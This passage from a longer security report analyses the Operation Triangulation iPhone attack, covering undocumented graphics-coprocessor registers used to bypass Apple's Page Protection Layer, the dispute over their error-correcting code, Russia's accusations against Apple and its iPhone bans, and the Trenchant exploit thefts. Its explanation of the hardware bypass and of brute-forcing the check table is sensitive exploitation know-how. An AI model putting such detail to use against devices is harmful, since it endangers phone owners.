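Kaspersky also does not say in its reports when it began monitoring the Wi-Fi network for mobile devices. If it was already doing so in 2019, a highly experienced security company missed the attack for years while the evidence passed through its own network. If it started shortly before 2023, the monitoring detected the attack quickly, and the long delay came from not having it sooner. The second possibility is much more encouraging for other organisations, but the published evidence does not show which is true.

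Wardle called Kaspersky a "super risky" target because an attacker would have to assume that the company would eventually catch them. Kaspersky did catch the attackers, but if they copied an employee's passwords in 2019, they had more than three years to use them before the company knew the passwords needed changing.

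## The undocumented Apple hardware registers

On most platforms, attackers who control the kernel have full control of the device, according to Schneier's *New iPhone Exploit Uses Four Zero-Days*. On recent iPhones, the Triangulation attackers also had to get past the Page Protection Layer (PPL). They bypassed it using undocumented hardware registers, the only part of the chain that Kaspersky's researchers have said they could not fully explain.

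### What the Page Protection Layer guards

Programs on a phone use virtual memory addresses, which the processor translates into physical addresses using page tables. Each entry in these tables records where a block of memory, called a page, is located and whether a program may read it, write to it or run it as code. Anyone who can edit the page tables can therefore make protected memory writable or allow data to be run as code.

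On older iPhones, the kernel edited the page tables itself, so an attacker who controlled the kernel could edit them too. On iPhones with the A12 chip (2018) or later, the PPL prevents the kernel from editing them directly. Azad (2020), writing for Google Project Zero, describes the PPL as "something of a 'kernel inside the kernel'". While the ordinary kernel is running, the page tables are read-only and the code that edits them cannot run. To change an entry, the kernel has to call one of a small set of PPL routines, which make the change for it.

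The PPL mainly protects code signing. An iPhone checks that each program has a valid signature, and the PPL is meant to stop anyone from altering the program after that check. Apple's *Operating system integrity* says the PPL does this "even in the face of a compromised kernel".

The Triangulation attackers had access to the phone's physical memory, but they could not simply write to the pages that the PPL guards. The phone crashes if an attacker maps such a page into a program's memory, as littlelailo explains in *Deep dive and technical analysis of the Coruna exploit framework*, a study of a later exploit kit. Without a way past the PPL, the attackers could have changed much in the kernel but would have struggled to run their own programs.

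Azad had looked for a way to break the PPL in 2020. Two of Azad's ideas resemble what the attackers did: using a coprocessor to write to protected memory, and using the addresses that control the hardware to switch off parts of the chip. Neither worked, but Azad was trying to break the PPL before taking over the kernel, which is harder than what the attackers needed to do. Azad then found an ordinary memory error in the PPL's code, which Apple fixed in iOS 13.6.

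### A write that the processor never checked

An iPhone's main chip contains many devices besides the main processor, such as the graphics unit and the power manager. The processor controls them through memory-mapped registers, small storage locations in the hardware that have addresses like those of ordinary memory. Writing to one of these addresses gives the device an instruction, such as to switch on. Apple's firmware includes a file called the device tree, which lists each device's addresses.

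Kaspersky's Boris Larin found that the exploit used six register addresses that were missing from the device tree. The exploit passed these registers the data to write, the physical address to write it to, and a check value calculated from the data. If everything was correct, the hardware itself wrote the data to that address, 64 bytes at a time.

Engineers call this direct memory access, because a device reaches memory without going through the main processor. The PPL restricts only what code on the main processor can do, so it did not block this write. The attackers used the feature mainly to change page table entries, and the main processor then treated the altered permissions as valid.

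The exploit supported the A12 to A16 chips, every new generation that Apple put into iPhones from 2018 to 2022. Larin also found the feature in the M1, an Apple chip for Macs. He ran macOS under m1n1, a tool that can record every use of chosen registers, and macOS never used the undocumented ones.

### Tracing the registers to the graphics coprocessor

Larin searched for the six addresses in the device trees of other models, in Apple's published source code, and in the kernel, boot loader and coprocessor firmware. He found no reference to them, so he checked which devices had addresses nearby. Most of the unknown addresses lay in a gap between two ranges belonging to the graphics coprocessor, a small processor that manages the graphics unit and runs its own firmware.

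Two further findings linked the unknown registers to the graphics hardware. The exploit first wrote to a register in the power manager, which had a different address on each generation of chip but always controlled power to the graphics hardware. And when Larin tried to use the unknown registers himself, the graphics coprocessor crashed almost at once, with an error message that named it.

Larin could then identify one of the six. The exploit used it in the same way as a function in Apple's published kernel code that halts a core of the main processor for debugging. That function relies on CoreSight, a debugging system from the chip designer ARM, and on some extra registers that Apple added for convenience. The graphics coprocessor has a similar block of registers, but the device tree does not give its address. The exploit also contained code to restart the coprocessor. Apple has not published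 code that does this for any processor, but Larin thought an outsider could easily have worked out how to do it by trial and error.

The other five registers, which performed the write, were in a second block that he could not identify. He could read the coprocessor's firmware because it is unencrypted, but it contained nothing about the registers.

### A code for correcting errors

The check value initially appeared to restrict access to the feature. The exploit calculated it from a table of 256 numbers. Larin searched a large collection of programs for that table and found no match. On 27 December 2023, Larin and colleagues described the calculation as a custom hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, and suggested that it protected the feature as long as nobody else knew how to compute it.

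Hector Martin, a hardware hacker who publishes as marcan, disagreed almost immediately. The security newsletter the grugq (2023) quoted him two days later as saying that the "hash" was "almost certainly not a hash" but an error-correcting code. Kaspersky accepted the correction on 9 January 2024 and identified the code as a Hamming code with a custom table.

Bits in memory sometimes flip by accident. An error-correcting code stores a few extra bits with the data so that the hardware can find the wrong bit and flip it back. Suppose the data has four bits, whose positions have the fixed patterns 011, 101, 110 and 111. To compute the extra bits, called the check value, the hardware takes the patterns for the positions that contain a 1 and puts a 1 in each column where an odd number of those patterns have a 1. For the data 1010, it combines 011 and 110 to get 101.

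If the last bit flips by accident, the data becomes 1011, and the hardware calculates 010 instead of 101. The two values differ in all three columns, which gives 111. That is the pattern for the fourth position, so the hardware can correct that bit.

Anyone who can test the hardware can discover the patterns. They write 1000 and try the eight possible check values until the hardware accepts 011. Testing all four positions this way takes at most 32 attempts, after which they can calculate the right check value for any data. A check based on a secret key can't be worked out one position at a time. With a 128-bit key, knowing one correct check value gives no practical help in finding the next, and an attacker would have to guess the whole key from 2<sup>128</sup> possibilities.

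Apple's code works like the small example. It splits each 64-byte block into two halves of 256 bits, and each half has a ten-bit check value, with 1,024 possible values. An outsider could therefore recover the table in at most 262,144 attempts. Martin, writing as marcan (2024), published a program that did this against a simulation of the hardware, and estimated that it would take "seconds to days" on real hardware. In the slow case, every attempt would require a restart of about seven seconds, so the maximum number of attempts would take about three weeks. The outsider would not need to repeat the work for each phone, since the exploit used one table for all five generations of chip.

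Kaspersky concluded from the code and from crashes during testing that the feature gives direct access to a cache, and now describes it as a tool for debugging one. A cache is fast memory that holds copies of recently used data, and many caches protect their contents with error-correcting codes. The hardware would normally calculate the code as it stores the data, but a feature that writes raw contents into a cache might well need the user to supply it. Larin's attempts to overwrite kernel code had also been unstable, succeeding once and otherwise crashing the device. Engineers would use such a tool to test error correction, which requires storing wrong data on purpose.

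### Apple's fix and its obscured labels

Apple (2023) closed this route, tracked as CVE-2023-38606, in iOS 16.6, released on 24 July. It could not alter chips it had already sold, so it added two address ranges that include the six registers to a list in the device tree. The kernel checks this list before it allows a program to map certain physical addresses. iTnews' *"Forgotten" debugging registers enabled Triangulation exploit against iPhones* describes the result as a block-list. Phones without the update remain exposed.

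Larin hoped to learn from the fix what the second block was. Other entries in the list have labels indicating what kind of hardware they cover, but Apple had obscured the labels on the two new ones. The size of the ranges does not help either, because the second covers almost three megabytes of addresses and the exploit used only five of them.

After Kaspersky published the bypass, jailbreak developers adopted it in their tools. They found that it worked up to iOS 16.5.1 on A12 to A14 chips but only up to 16.5 on the A15 and A16, according to iDownloadBlog's *Dopamine jailbreak developer says recent PPL bypass won’t support iOS 16.5.1*. A later version of the attackers' exploit treats an even earlier release, the fourth beta of iOS 16.5, as patched. *Coruna*, on Kaspersky's Securelist blog, attributes this to the company's report to Apple. The beta probably blocked another part of the exploit,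 since the jailbreak developers could still use the registers in the final release of 16.5.

Apple is not known to have explained the registers since. *Operating system integrity* covers the PPL and the system that replaces it on newer iPhones but does not mention the registers.

The PPL forced the attackers to find and maintain another exploit, so Larin and colleagues went too far in concluding that advanced hardware protections are useless against a sophisticated attacker as long as other hardware can bypass them. But a company that buys iPhones for its staff cannot check the chips for undocumented features like this one. Kaspersky's specialists found it only because they had captured an exploit that used it, and even then they could not identify all the registers.

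### How the attackers could have known

Kaspersky accepts that the attackers might have found the feature by experiment and could have recovered the table by brute force. The rest would have been much harder. The attackers would have had to discover that a powerful tool for debugging the cache existed and that it used a Hamming code, find the registers, and work out what each one did and in what order to use them. Martin wrote that the attackers "most likely" recovered the table by testing the hardware, and that nobody needed a leak or an insider to get it. His argument about the table is convincing, but his program was given the other information they would have needed.

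There is still a good case that an outsider found the registers by experiment. Apple's published code describes similar debugging registers for the main processor, which gives an outsider a reason to look for them on a coprocessor. Martin already knew about the main processor's registers and thought it made sense for the coprocessors to have them too. "Someone had a lightbulb moment," he wrote. Crashes can also provide clues. Larin learned from an error message which device he had disturbed. From November 2020, anyone could also buy an M1 Mac, which contains the feature and, unlike an iPhone, lets its owner run low-level software such as m1n1.

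The timing is compatible with this. Coruna, the exploit kit that contains the updated Triangulation exploit, uses the registers against iOS 14, which Apple released in September 2020, and a different PPL bypass against iOS 13. The developers may not have known about the registers long before the M1 went on sale. This is weak evidence, because they may have chosen whichever bypass worked best on each version.

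Coruna's developers also seem to have known this part of the chip unusually well. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) lists five PPL bypasses in the kit that together cover iOS 13 to 17.4, and Kaspersky is confident that the same author wrote the kernel exploits in Coruna and Triangulation. According to littlelailo, all five bypasses go through the graphics coprocessor, though littlelailo studied only the newest in depth, so the claim about the other four is less certain. Most of Apple's coprocessors have a hardware filter that restricts which memory they can reach. The graphics coprocessor has none, probably because a filter would slow it down, and relies on a small protection layer of its own. The newest bypass exploits a different flaw, in how the coprocessor wakes from hibernation, but on some chips it also clears a register that reports errors in the coprocessor's cache.

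People who had spent years on one component would be more likely than others to find its undocumented registers, but a team with a long-standing source at Apple could also have learned about them.

Apple may also have revealed the feature by accident. Larin told Ars Technica that Kaspersky was considering "accidental disclosure in past firmware or source code releases". He had broken into the Blu-ray drives of Sony's PlayStation consoles in a similar way, using memory-access registers that Sony had stopped using but whose workings were still visible in older firmware. His searches of Apple's firmware and source code turned up nothing similar, and he strongly doubts that any firmware Apple shipped to customers ever used the feature. But he could have missed a single release that mentioned it before Apple removed the reference.

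Confidential documents or internal test software, either stolen or obtained from an insider, would have given the attackers the details that are hardest to learn by experiment. Daring Fireball's *‘Triangulation’* (2023) quotes Ars Technica's view that few people, if any, outside Apple and chip suppliers such as ARM knew of the feature. Larin does not know whether Apple designed the second block or bought the design from another company. If Apple bought it, the attackers could have stolen the information from the supplier as well as from Apple. No document or person connected with such a leak has come to light, but this is weak evidence against one, because a successful theft might never become public.

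The most serious allegation is that Apple helped the attackers on purpose. Gibson (2024), in *The Mystery of CVE-2023-38606*, called the feature a "deliberately designed, implemented, and protected backdoor" that Apple had kept through five generations of chips. The claim of protection relied heavily on the supposed secret hash. Gibson spoke a week before Kaspersky published its correction, although Martin's objection was already public. There are ordinary reasons for a cache to have an error-correcting code and for chip makers to keep debugging tools from one generation to the next.

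The feature would also be an odd choice for a back door, because it is useless until an attacker has broken into the phone and taken over the kernel. Apple had a good reason to obscure the labels, even though they look suspicious, because clear ones could have revealed the registers' purpose to other attackers while many phones still lacked the update.

None of this rules out more limited help, in which Apple built the feature for its own engineers and someone there later described it to an intelligence service. In June 2023, the Russian government accused Apple of working with American intelligence. But Kaspersky did not describe the registers publicly until that December, and nothing it found in them shows that Apple helped anyone.

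The most likely explanation is that a specialised team worked out how to use the registers by experiment. Each step has a plausible public starting point, and the same developers seem to have kept finding flaws in the same coprocessor. Stolen information is almost as likely, and would more easily explain the second block. Apple could settle much of the argument about a back door by saying what the registers were for, but that would not show how the attackers learned to use them.

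## The FSB's accusation against Apple and Russia's iPhone bans

The claim that Apple helped the attackers dates from 1 June 2023, the day Operation Triangulation became public. A few hours before Kaspersky's announcement, Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) said it had uncovered an American intelligence operation against iPhones. TASS's *FSB uncovers US intelligence operation via malware on Apple mobile phones* gives most of the statement in English. The FSB said that several thousand iPhones were infected, and that the victims included Russian subscribers, people with foreign numbers and people using SIM cards registered to embassies in Russia, including those of NATO and post-Soviet countries, Israel, Syria and China.

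Some news outlets took the victims to be Russian diplomats abroad, including RFE/RL in *Russian Security Service Claims Thousands Of Diplomats' iPhones Hacked*. TASS's translation describes missions in Russia, so the FSB probably meant foreign diplomats in Moscow.

The FSB claimed that an attack took place, that the United States ran it, and that Apple helped. The evidence for the attack is strong, the evidence for US responsibility is circumstantial, and there is almost no evidence that Apple helped.

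### Whether it was the same attack

Kaspersky's evidence shows that someone attacked its staff, and some outsiders later confirmed infections. There is only the FSB's word for its claims about the several thousand phones and the embassies. The main link between the two announcements is a statement by Russia's National Coordination Centre for Computer Incidents. According to Axios' *Russia accuses U.S. of hacking thousands of iPhones*, the centre said that Kaspersky's indicators of compromise (traces such as the names of the attackers' servers) were the same as the FSB's.

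The Record's *Russia accuses US of hacking thousands of Apple devices* (2023) reports that a Kaspersky spokeswoman first said the company could not verify a connection between the two, then within an hour sent a new comment pointing to the centre's statement. Several hours later Ivan Kwiatkowski, a senior Kaspersky researcher, tweeted that they were "in fact related".

The match is weaker evidence than it sounds. *Russia's FSB says NSA hacked iPhones in cyber-espionage campaign* (Cimpanu, 2023) reports that the centre belongs to the FSB, so it was hardly an independent check. CyberScoop's *Russian government accuses Apple of colluding with NSA in iPhone spy operation* adds that an official Russian alert that day cited Kaspersky's report, so the indicators may have come from that report. To show that the FSB had found the attack separately, the centre would have had to publish something Kaspersky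 had not, such as another server name, and neither article mentions it doing so.

Even so, the FSB and Kaspersky were almost certainly describing the same campaign, because two unrelated operations against iPhones in Moscow are unlikely to have been announced on the same day.

The FSB may have reached its much larger number by searching telecom operators' traffic for the attackers' servers. It said it had noticed the anomalies while securing Russia's telecommunications infrastructure. Such a search would have let it count phones without examining any of them, and the operators' records would show which SIM cards belonged to embassies. This is a guess, but if it is right, the count could include phones that contacted the first server, failed the validators' checks and never received the implant.

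### Who ran it

The FSB blamed "US intelligence agencies" without offering evidence. It named the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, only when alleging that Apple cooperated with the agency. Later summaries often omit this distinction. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Russian iPhone users* (2023), for example, lists the attack as one that Russian security services attributed to the NSA. The NSA declined to comment.

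The FSB had reasons to accuse the Americans whether or not they were guilty. Turton and Rudnitsky note that a month earlier, the US Justice Department had announced that it had disrupted a hacking campaign by an FSB unit. Oleg Shakirov, a Russian cyber policy expert, called the FSB's statement "quasi-attribution", meaning it was fairly specific but lacked technical details. The FSB had made a similar accusation that April.

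There is still a reasonable case against the United States. Its government had banned Kaspersky's software from federal systems in 2017 over fears of espionage, and Kaspersky had published research on hackers with suspected American links. Researchers working with the CIA had also spent years trying to break the iPhone's security, according to leaked documents described in The Intercept's *The CIA Campaign to Steal Apple's Secrets* (2015). Zack Ganot, who runs an Israeli security company, told Turton and Rudnitsky that the attack's sophistication left "just a handful of the world's most powerful players" as possible culprits.

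Some of that handful are not American. Nearly a decade earlier, malware called Duqu 2.0 had hit Kaspersky, and SecurityWeek's *Apple Denies Helping US Government Hack Russian iPhones* notes that Israeli intelligence is suspected of creating it. Israel is a slightly less likely suspect here because its own diplomats are on the FSB's list of victims. America's allies are on the list too, but the Belgacom case suggests that an alliance does not rule out spying. A government could also have bought the exploit chain, in which case its sophistication would reflect the seller's ability more than the government's.

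Kaspersky has not named a culprit. Dmitry Galov, who heads its Russian research centre, said in 2024 that the company was confident a state had sponsored the attack but lacked the technical data to identify which one. The United States is the most likely suspect, judging by motive and ability. Later claims about who wrote the exploit code are also relevant, although whoever wrote it did not necessarily use it.

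### Whether Apple helped

The FSB seems to have inferred Apple's help from the vulnerabilities themselves, and English translations differ on the key phrase. In CyberScoop's version, the malware exploited flaws "provided by the manufacturer". Interfax's *Russia's FSB says it uncovered U.S. security services' operation involving Apple devices* uses "set by the manufacturer". Both suggest that Apple put the flaws there on purpose. TASS uses "vulnerabilities in the manufacturer's software", which describes almost any flaw exploited on an iPhone.

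An exploited flaw is poor evidence that Apple colluded. As Motherboard pointed out, governments and private companies often find vulnerabilities in popular products and typically exploit them without the maker's help. The CIA documents also count against the FSB's claim that Apple gives American intelligence wide opportunities for surveillance, because an agency with that much help would have had less need to break the phones' security itself. But the documents are old, and cooperation could have started later. The undocumented hardware registers are the only technical finding that gives the allegation any support.

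Apple replied that it had never helped a government put a back door into its products and never would. Dmitry Medvedev, deputy head of Russia's Security Council, answered that a big technology company that denies cooperating with intelligence services is either lying or about to go bust. By that reasoning, no denial could count in Apple's favour. Still, Apple's denial covers only back doors that the company built for a government, not information that an employee might have leaked, and Apple did not comment on whether anyone had hacked iPhones in Russia.

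Apple also stressed that Kaspersky had not claimed the attack worked on anything newer than iOS 15.7. SecurityWeek wrongly took this as a sign that the attackers had used no zero-days. Apple did not fix the kernel flaw until 21 June, and Sophos' *Apple patch fixes zero-day kernel hole reported by Kaspersky* notes that Apple credited three Kaspersky researchers by name.

Apple credited Kaspersky for its reports, but in June 2024 Galov told the Russian outlet RTVI that Apple had refused to pay a bug bounty, the reward it offers researchers who report flaws. He said that Kaspersky did not need the money and that large companies often give such payments to charity, but that Apple had refused to do this too, according to GBHackers (2024). In The Record's *Apple refused to pay bug bounty to Russian cybersecurity firm Kaspersky Lab*, a Kaspersky spokesperson says Apple's security team cited its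 policy. Apple did not comment, so only Kaspersky's account is public.

Apple had suspended product sales in Russia in 2022, and paying a Russian company that the US government treated as a security threat would have been awkward. Apple's refusal to pay Kaspersky a bounty is therefore not evidence that it resented losing a back door. But bounties exist to give researchers a reason to report flaws instead of selling them, and Kaspersky did not say whether the refusal would affect what it discloses in future.

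### The bans of 2023

The first reported ban came more than two months before the FSB's statement. On 20 March 2023 the newspaper Kommersant reported that the Kremlin had told staff involved in Vladimir Putin's 2024 re-election campaign to give up their iPhones by 1 April. The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Bans iPhones for Officials Involved in Putin's 2024 Re-Election* (2023) lists their departments as domestic policy, public projects, the State Council and IT. One official said of the iPhone, "Either throw it away or give it to children." The Kremlin reportedly urged staff to switch to Android phones or to Chinese or Russian alternatives.

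Kaspersky had noticed the suspicious traffic at the beginning of that year, so the Kremlin may already have known about the attack. But no public evidence shows that it did, and the FSB had wanted restrictions for years. Andrey Soldatov, an expert on Russia's security services, said the presidential administration had resisted them "simply because they liked iPhones", according to a Financial Times report reposted by Today in the Markets as *Thousands of Russian officials to give up iPhones over US spying fears*.

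More bans followed the FSB's statement:

- **June.** Officials could no longer use iPhones for work or in cabinet meetings, according to sources of the journalist Farida Rustamova. The Moscow Times' *Russian Gov't Officials Banned From Bringing iPhones Into Cabinet Meetings* (2023) says the rule covered deputy prime ministers, ministers and other staff.
- **13 July.** Rostec, the state-owned defence group, confirmed a ban on Apple devices for work in all its entities, as TASS's *Rostec employees banned from using Apple devices for business* (2023) reports.
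- **17 July.** The trade ministry's ban on iPhones for work, including work email, took effect. The finance and energy ministries had similar bans in place or on the way.
- **August.** The digital ministry barred its staff from opening work email and applications on Apple devices. Interfax's *Russian Digital Development Ministry prohibits employees from using iPhone, iPad devices* (2023) also names the education ministry among those with bans.

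Apart from the rule for cabinet meetings, these bans covered only work, and Rostec and the digital ministry explicitly allowed private use. IT departments could enforce the rule on email because they could see when someone opened a work account on an iPhone, but other rules were harder to enforce. Alexey Lukatsky, a Russian security specialist, said most officials had ignored earlier restrictions on using uncertified devices for work email. On the day of the FSB's statement, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said up to 30% of the presidential administration's staff still used iPhones privately. Asked about a ban, he replied, "We don't have the power to even recommend that," according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Officials Continue to Use iPhones Despite US Espionage Fears* (2023).

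### iPhones in Russian offices since then

State contracts for iPhones from January to September 2024 were worth 6.9 million roubles, four times as much as a year earlier, according to Marrow (2024) in *Russian government iPhone purchases rise despite security concerns, Vedomosti reports*. This is weak evidence of open defiance of the bans, because the total was only about $71,000, enough for perhaps 70 phones at $1,000 each. The main buyers listed in www1.ru's *Нам не страшен шпионаж* (2024) were a St Petersburg heating company, a regional television company, a technology park and the State Kremlin Palace, none of which is a ministry known to have a ban.

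iPhones had still not disappeared from political offices by 2026. That June, Anatoly Wasserman, a member of the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, called them a threat to civil servants and said he had moved his own assistants to Android, as reported by Миронова (2026), in *Вассерман пересадил помощниц с iPhone на Android*. In August, CNews' *Больше никаких MacBook и iPad* (2026) reported that the law still had a large loophole through which state bodies were buying foreign equipment, and that it might soon close.

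Russia has no general ban on iPhones. The digital ministry said in July 2026 that it did not plan to disable them, according to Life.ru's *Слухи об отключении iPhone развеяны* (2026). By then the dispute was increasingly about who controls the phones and their data. In June, Apple had removed the Russian company VK's apps, including the messenger Max, from its App Store, so iPhone owners could no longer install or update them, according to CNews' *Зеркальный ответ?* (2026). In September, a Duma deputy advised Russians not to buy iPhones because Apple could lock them remotely, according to Новиков's *В Госдуме россиянам советуют постепенно отказываться от iPhone* (2026).

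Then Russia added Apple to a surveillance register. Udinmwen (2026), in *Russia tightens control over foreign technology*, reports that the authorities want Apple to keep data for three years and give them access to private communications. The FSB had accused Apple of giving the Americans much the same kind of access.

### What changing phones protects against

Triangulation would not have worked on an Android phone, because the attackers wrote the whole exploit chain for Apple's software. Needing a second chain for Android could stop a buyer who can afford only one, but it probably wouldn't stop a government able to build Triangulation, given how quickly Google Project Zero wrote its Pixel 9 exploits.

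Switching brands does even less to address the fear that the manufacturer is helping the Americans, because Google, which develops Android, is also an American company. A Chinese phone would require trust in a different foreign manufacturer. The Russian-made Aurora operating system avoids both problems, but the Financial Times called it rudimentary, and a system with few users is likely to attract few independent researchers to find its flaws.

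The rules on work use keep official email and documents off the iPhone, so an implant cannot copy them from there. However, an official who follows these rules may still carry a private iPhone, which an implant can use to record conversations and track the official's movements. The reported rule for cabinet meetings prevents recording in those meetings only if it applies to every phone in the room.

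Switching from iPhones to Android can also delay security updates. Apple fixed the kernel flaw for its supported phones within three weeks of Kaspersky's announcement, but Android owners depend on their phone's manufacturer, and the Pixel's fix for the Dolby flaw came late. The digital ministry made this worse by refusing to buy replacements, so its employees use their own Android phones, some of which may be too old to receive updates. Resetting and updating the iPhone, as Kaspersky advised, fixes the known flaws without this delay.

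Western governments have reached the opposite judgement about iPhones. Apple's *iPhone and iPad approved to handle classified NATO information* (2026) announced that, after testing by the German government, NATO countries can use them without special software or settings for information classified up to "restricted", the lowest level. The approval shows that the phones meet the standard for that level, but it doesn't show that they would withstand a zero-day chain.

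The most useful Russian rule covers all smartphones. When the first ban became public, Peskov said that Kremlin staff do not use any smartphone for official purposes, because "any smartphone is quite a transparent mechanism". If an AI lab banned only iPhones, an attacker would mostly just have to buy different exploits. Keeping work accounts off all phones, and all phones out of confidential meetings, would reduce what the attacker could get.

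## The exploit developer warned by Apple, and the thefts at Trenchant

Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris, finds undisclosed flaws in software, turns them into hacking tools and sells these to the US government and its close allies. It already kept the code, its most valuable work, away from phones by storing it on an air-gapped network, meaning one with no connection to the internet.

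Two stories about Trenchant came out within days of each other in October 2025. One was that Apple had warned a former Trenchant developer that someone had targeted his iPhone with mercenary spyware. The other was that prosecutors had charged Trenchant's former general manager, Peter Williams, with stealing the company's tools and selling them to a buyer in Russia.

### A warning on a private phone

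Lorenzo Franceschi-Bicchierai reported the developer's story in TechCrunch on 21 October 2025, without giving the man's real name. The developer built zero-day exploits and spyware for iPhones at Trenchant until early that year. On 5 March, Apple warned him in a message on his personal phone that it had detected a mercenary spyware attack against the device. He switched the phone off, put it away and went out to buy another.

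Two days later the developer contacted an expert in spyware forensics, whose initial analysis found no sign of infection. The expert recommended a deeper analysis, but the developer wasn't comfortable handing over the full backup of his phone that it required, so the investigation stopped.

It is therefore unclear whether anyone got into the phone. Apple's warning means only that the company saw signs of an attack, and the expert thought the attackers might have stopped after the early stages. But a successful attack could have produced the same result. Triangulation left so little in a backup that Kaspersky needed its network logs to know where to look. By switching the phone off, the developer would also have removed any implant that ran only in memory. A full backup would have made finding something more likely, though the expert said that recent cases were getting harder and that some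 phones showed nothing.

Three people with direct knowledge told TechCrunch that Apple had sent similar warnings to other spyware and exploit developers in the preceding months. The article does not name those developers or their employers, so outsiders cannot check how many received warnings.

### The dismissal

Trenchant had just fired the developer when the warning arrived, so he had no employer to investigate it for him. According to *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, an account in Zero Day by the journalist Kim Zetter that draws heavily on court documents, the company called him to its London office in February 2025 for what he thought was a team-building exercise. Instead, Williams told him on a video call that Trenchant suspected him of also working for another firm and was suspending him. The company took his electronics, including his work phone, and later fired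 him.

The developer says Williams never gave him a reason. Colleagues told him afterwards that Trenchant suspected him of stealing zero-day exploits for Google's Chrome browser. He denies it and says he worked only on iPhones and had no access to Chrome exploits. Three former colleagues also told TechCrunch that he had no such access. He believes the company made him a scapegoat, a claim SecurityWeek also reported. L3Harris declined to comment to TechCrunch.

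### What Williams sold

The facts about Williams are much better established, because he pleaded guilty. In *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (2025), the US Department of Justice charged him with stealing seven trade secrets between April 2022 and June 2025, and an eighth between June and August 2025. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, his contracts were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, of which he received $1.3 million.

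The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* calls the eight items "cyber-exploit components", while the Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) calls them zero-day exploits. A component could be a single link in an exploit chain, in which case the buyer would still have needed the other links. Trenchant sold both complete tools and separate parts.

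Prosecutors have never said which software the tools attacked, but at least one tool was probably for phones. In September 2023 the buyer announced that it would pay between $200,000 and $20 million for some phone exploits. That December, Williams signed a contract to sell one item for $2 million. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) quotes a court document that describes this price as "consistent with a public bug bounty" from that September. This evidence is far from enough to confirm a later suggestion that Trenchant wrote parts of the Coruna exploit kit.

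Prosecutors called the buyer only "Company 3" in court, according to CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits*. On the day of the sentence, the US government identified the buyer as Operation Zero and sanctioned it. Operation Zero is the trading name of Matrix LLC, a St Petersburg company that Sergey Zelenyuk owns. According to Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, it claims to buy exploits from developers and resell them outside NATO, including to the Russian government.

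Less is known about where the tools went next. MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* quotes the US Treasury as saying that Operation Zero sold them to "at least one unauthorized user". Williams recognised code he had sold being used by a South Korean broker, and went on to sell at least one more tool. After the guilty plea, the US Attorney for the District of Columbia said that foreign hackers had "likely used" the exploits against numerous victims, but gave no example.

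Williams's lawyer argued that the tools were commercial products, not classified ones, and that prosecutors had no evidence he knew or intended that they would reach the Russian government. Prosecutors did charge him only with theft of trade secrets, but Operation Zero openly advertised that the Russian government was a customer, so he must at least have known that the tools were likely to end up there.

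The size of the loss is also uncertain. According to the Department of Justice, Williams admitted costing his employer $35 million, but this figure seems to come from his own estimate for just two of the eight tools. Prosecutors asked for that sum in restitution, but Zero Day reported in May 2026 that the court had set total restitution at $11.3 million. The company's evidence about its losses is sealed.

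### An inquiry under the thief's control

In October 2024, the month Williams became general manager, the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. The company opened an internal inquiry and had Williams oversee the investigator. In November it told the FBI that the inquiry had found no compromise of the secure network, except that a former employee had connected an air-gapped device to the internet. The iPhone developer still worked at Trenchant then, so the former employee was probably someone else.

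Williams kept selling after the FBI began its own investigation. In June 2025 he agreed to supply the eighth item for $500,000, and he sent the code days before a voluntary interview with FBI agents on 2 July. The agents asked how someone could have taken the tools without setting off an alarm. He suggested that an insider could have copied them from the secure network to a phone or an external drive.

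He had done more or less that, copying the code to a portable hard drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney, moving it to a personal computer and removing anything that pointed to him or Trenchant. On 6 August, about an hour into a second interview, the agents showed him his contracts and the records of his cryptocurrency payments, and he confessed.

### How far the two stories connect

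Williams suspended the developer while he himself was stealing from the company they both worked for. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* said in February 2026 that the court documents did not address whether Williams had framed the developer. Zero Day's later and fuller account reports that prosecutors accuse Williams of standing idly by while a subordinate took the blame for his thefts. The subordinate is almost certainly the iPhone developer. Prosecutors are accusing Williams of keeping silent, which is less than planting evidence or choosing a culprit. It is unknown whether any of the eight tools were the Chrome exploits that the developer's colleagues mentioned.

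Williams's guilty plea clears the developer of the thefts that Williams admitted. It doesn't rule out thefts by someone else, although there is no public evidence of a second thief.

The link between the thefts and the spyware is much weaker. The developer believes the attack on his phone was related to his departure, and the dates are consistent with that. By 5 March the FBI had been investigating the leak for about four months, and Trenchant had singled him out a month earlier. An agency that thought he was selling exploits to Russia would have had good reason to search his phone. However, there is no evidence that any investigator used spyware on him. Because an Apple warning can come months after the attack, someone may also have targeted him before he was under suspicion.

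A less convincing explanation is that Operation Zero or one of its customers targeted him after seeing the quality of Trenchant's work. Williams sold the tools under the name John Taylor and had removed identifying details from the code, so the buyer may not have known which company they came from, let alone who worked there.

More likely, a foreign intelligence service or a competitor wanted what he knew about iPhone exploits. The warnings to other developers fit this explanation better than a leak investigation, which would give nobody a reason to spy on people at unrelated companies. If everyone Apple warned turned out to have worked at Trenchant, a leak investigation would be the better explanation.

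### Knowing the defences

The exploit developer knows far more about such attacks than almost any employee of an AI lab, but he learned of this one from Apple. His knowledge probably made him a target, though it may also have helped him avoid infection.

The attacker could not have reached Trenchant's code through the developer's personal phone unless he had broken the rules and put some there. But they could have read his messages to colleagues and learned who worked on which platform, and perhaps who was unhappy or short of money. In a letter to the court, Williams said he had suffered from depression, burnout and financial difficulties when he decided to steal. People discuss such things on their private phones, so an intelligence service that infects one employee's phone may find another employee it can recruit.

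Williams approached Operation Zero himself, apparently without being recruited, and prosecutors say he chose it because it paid the highest prices on the open market. His background would have reassured most employers, because he had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency in a team that reportedly vetted the products protecting classified networks. He earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant over the period of the thefts, so even spending $715,000 on luxury holidays might not have looked odd.

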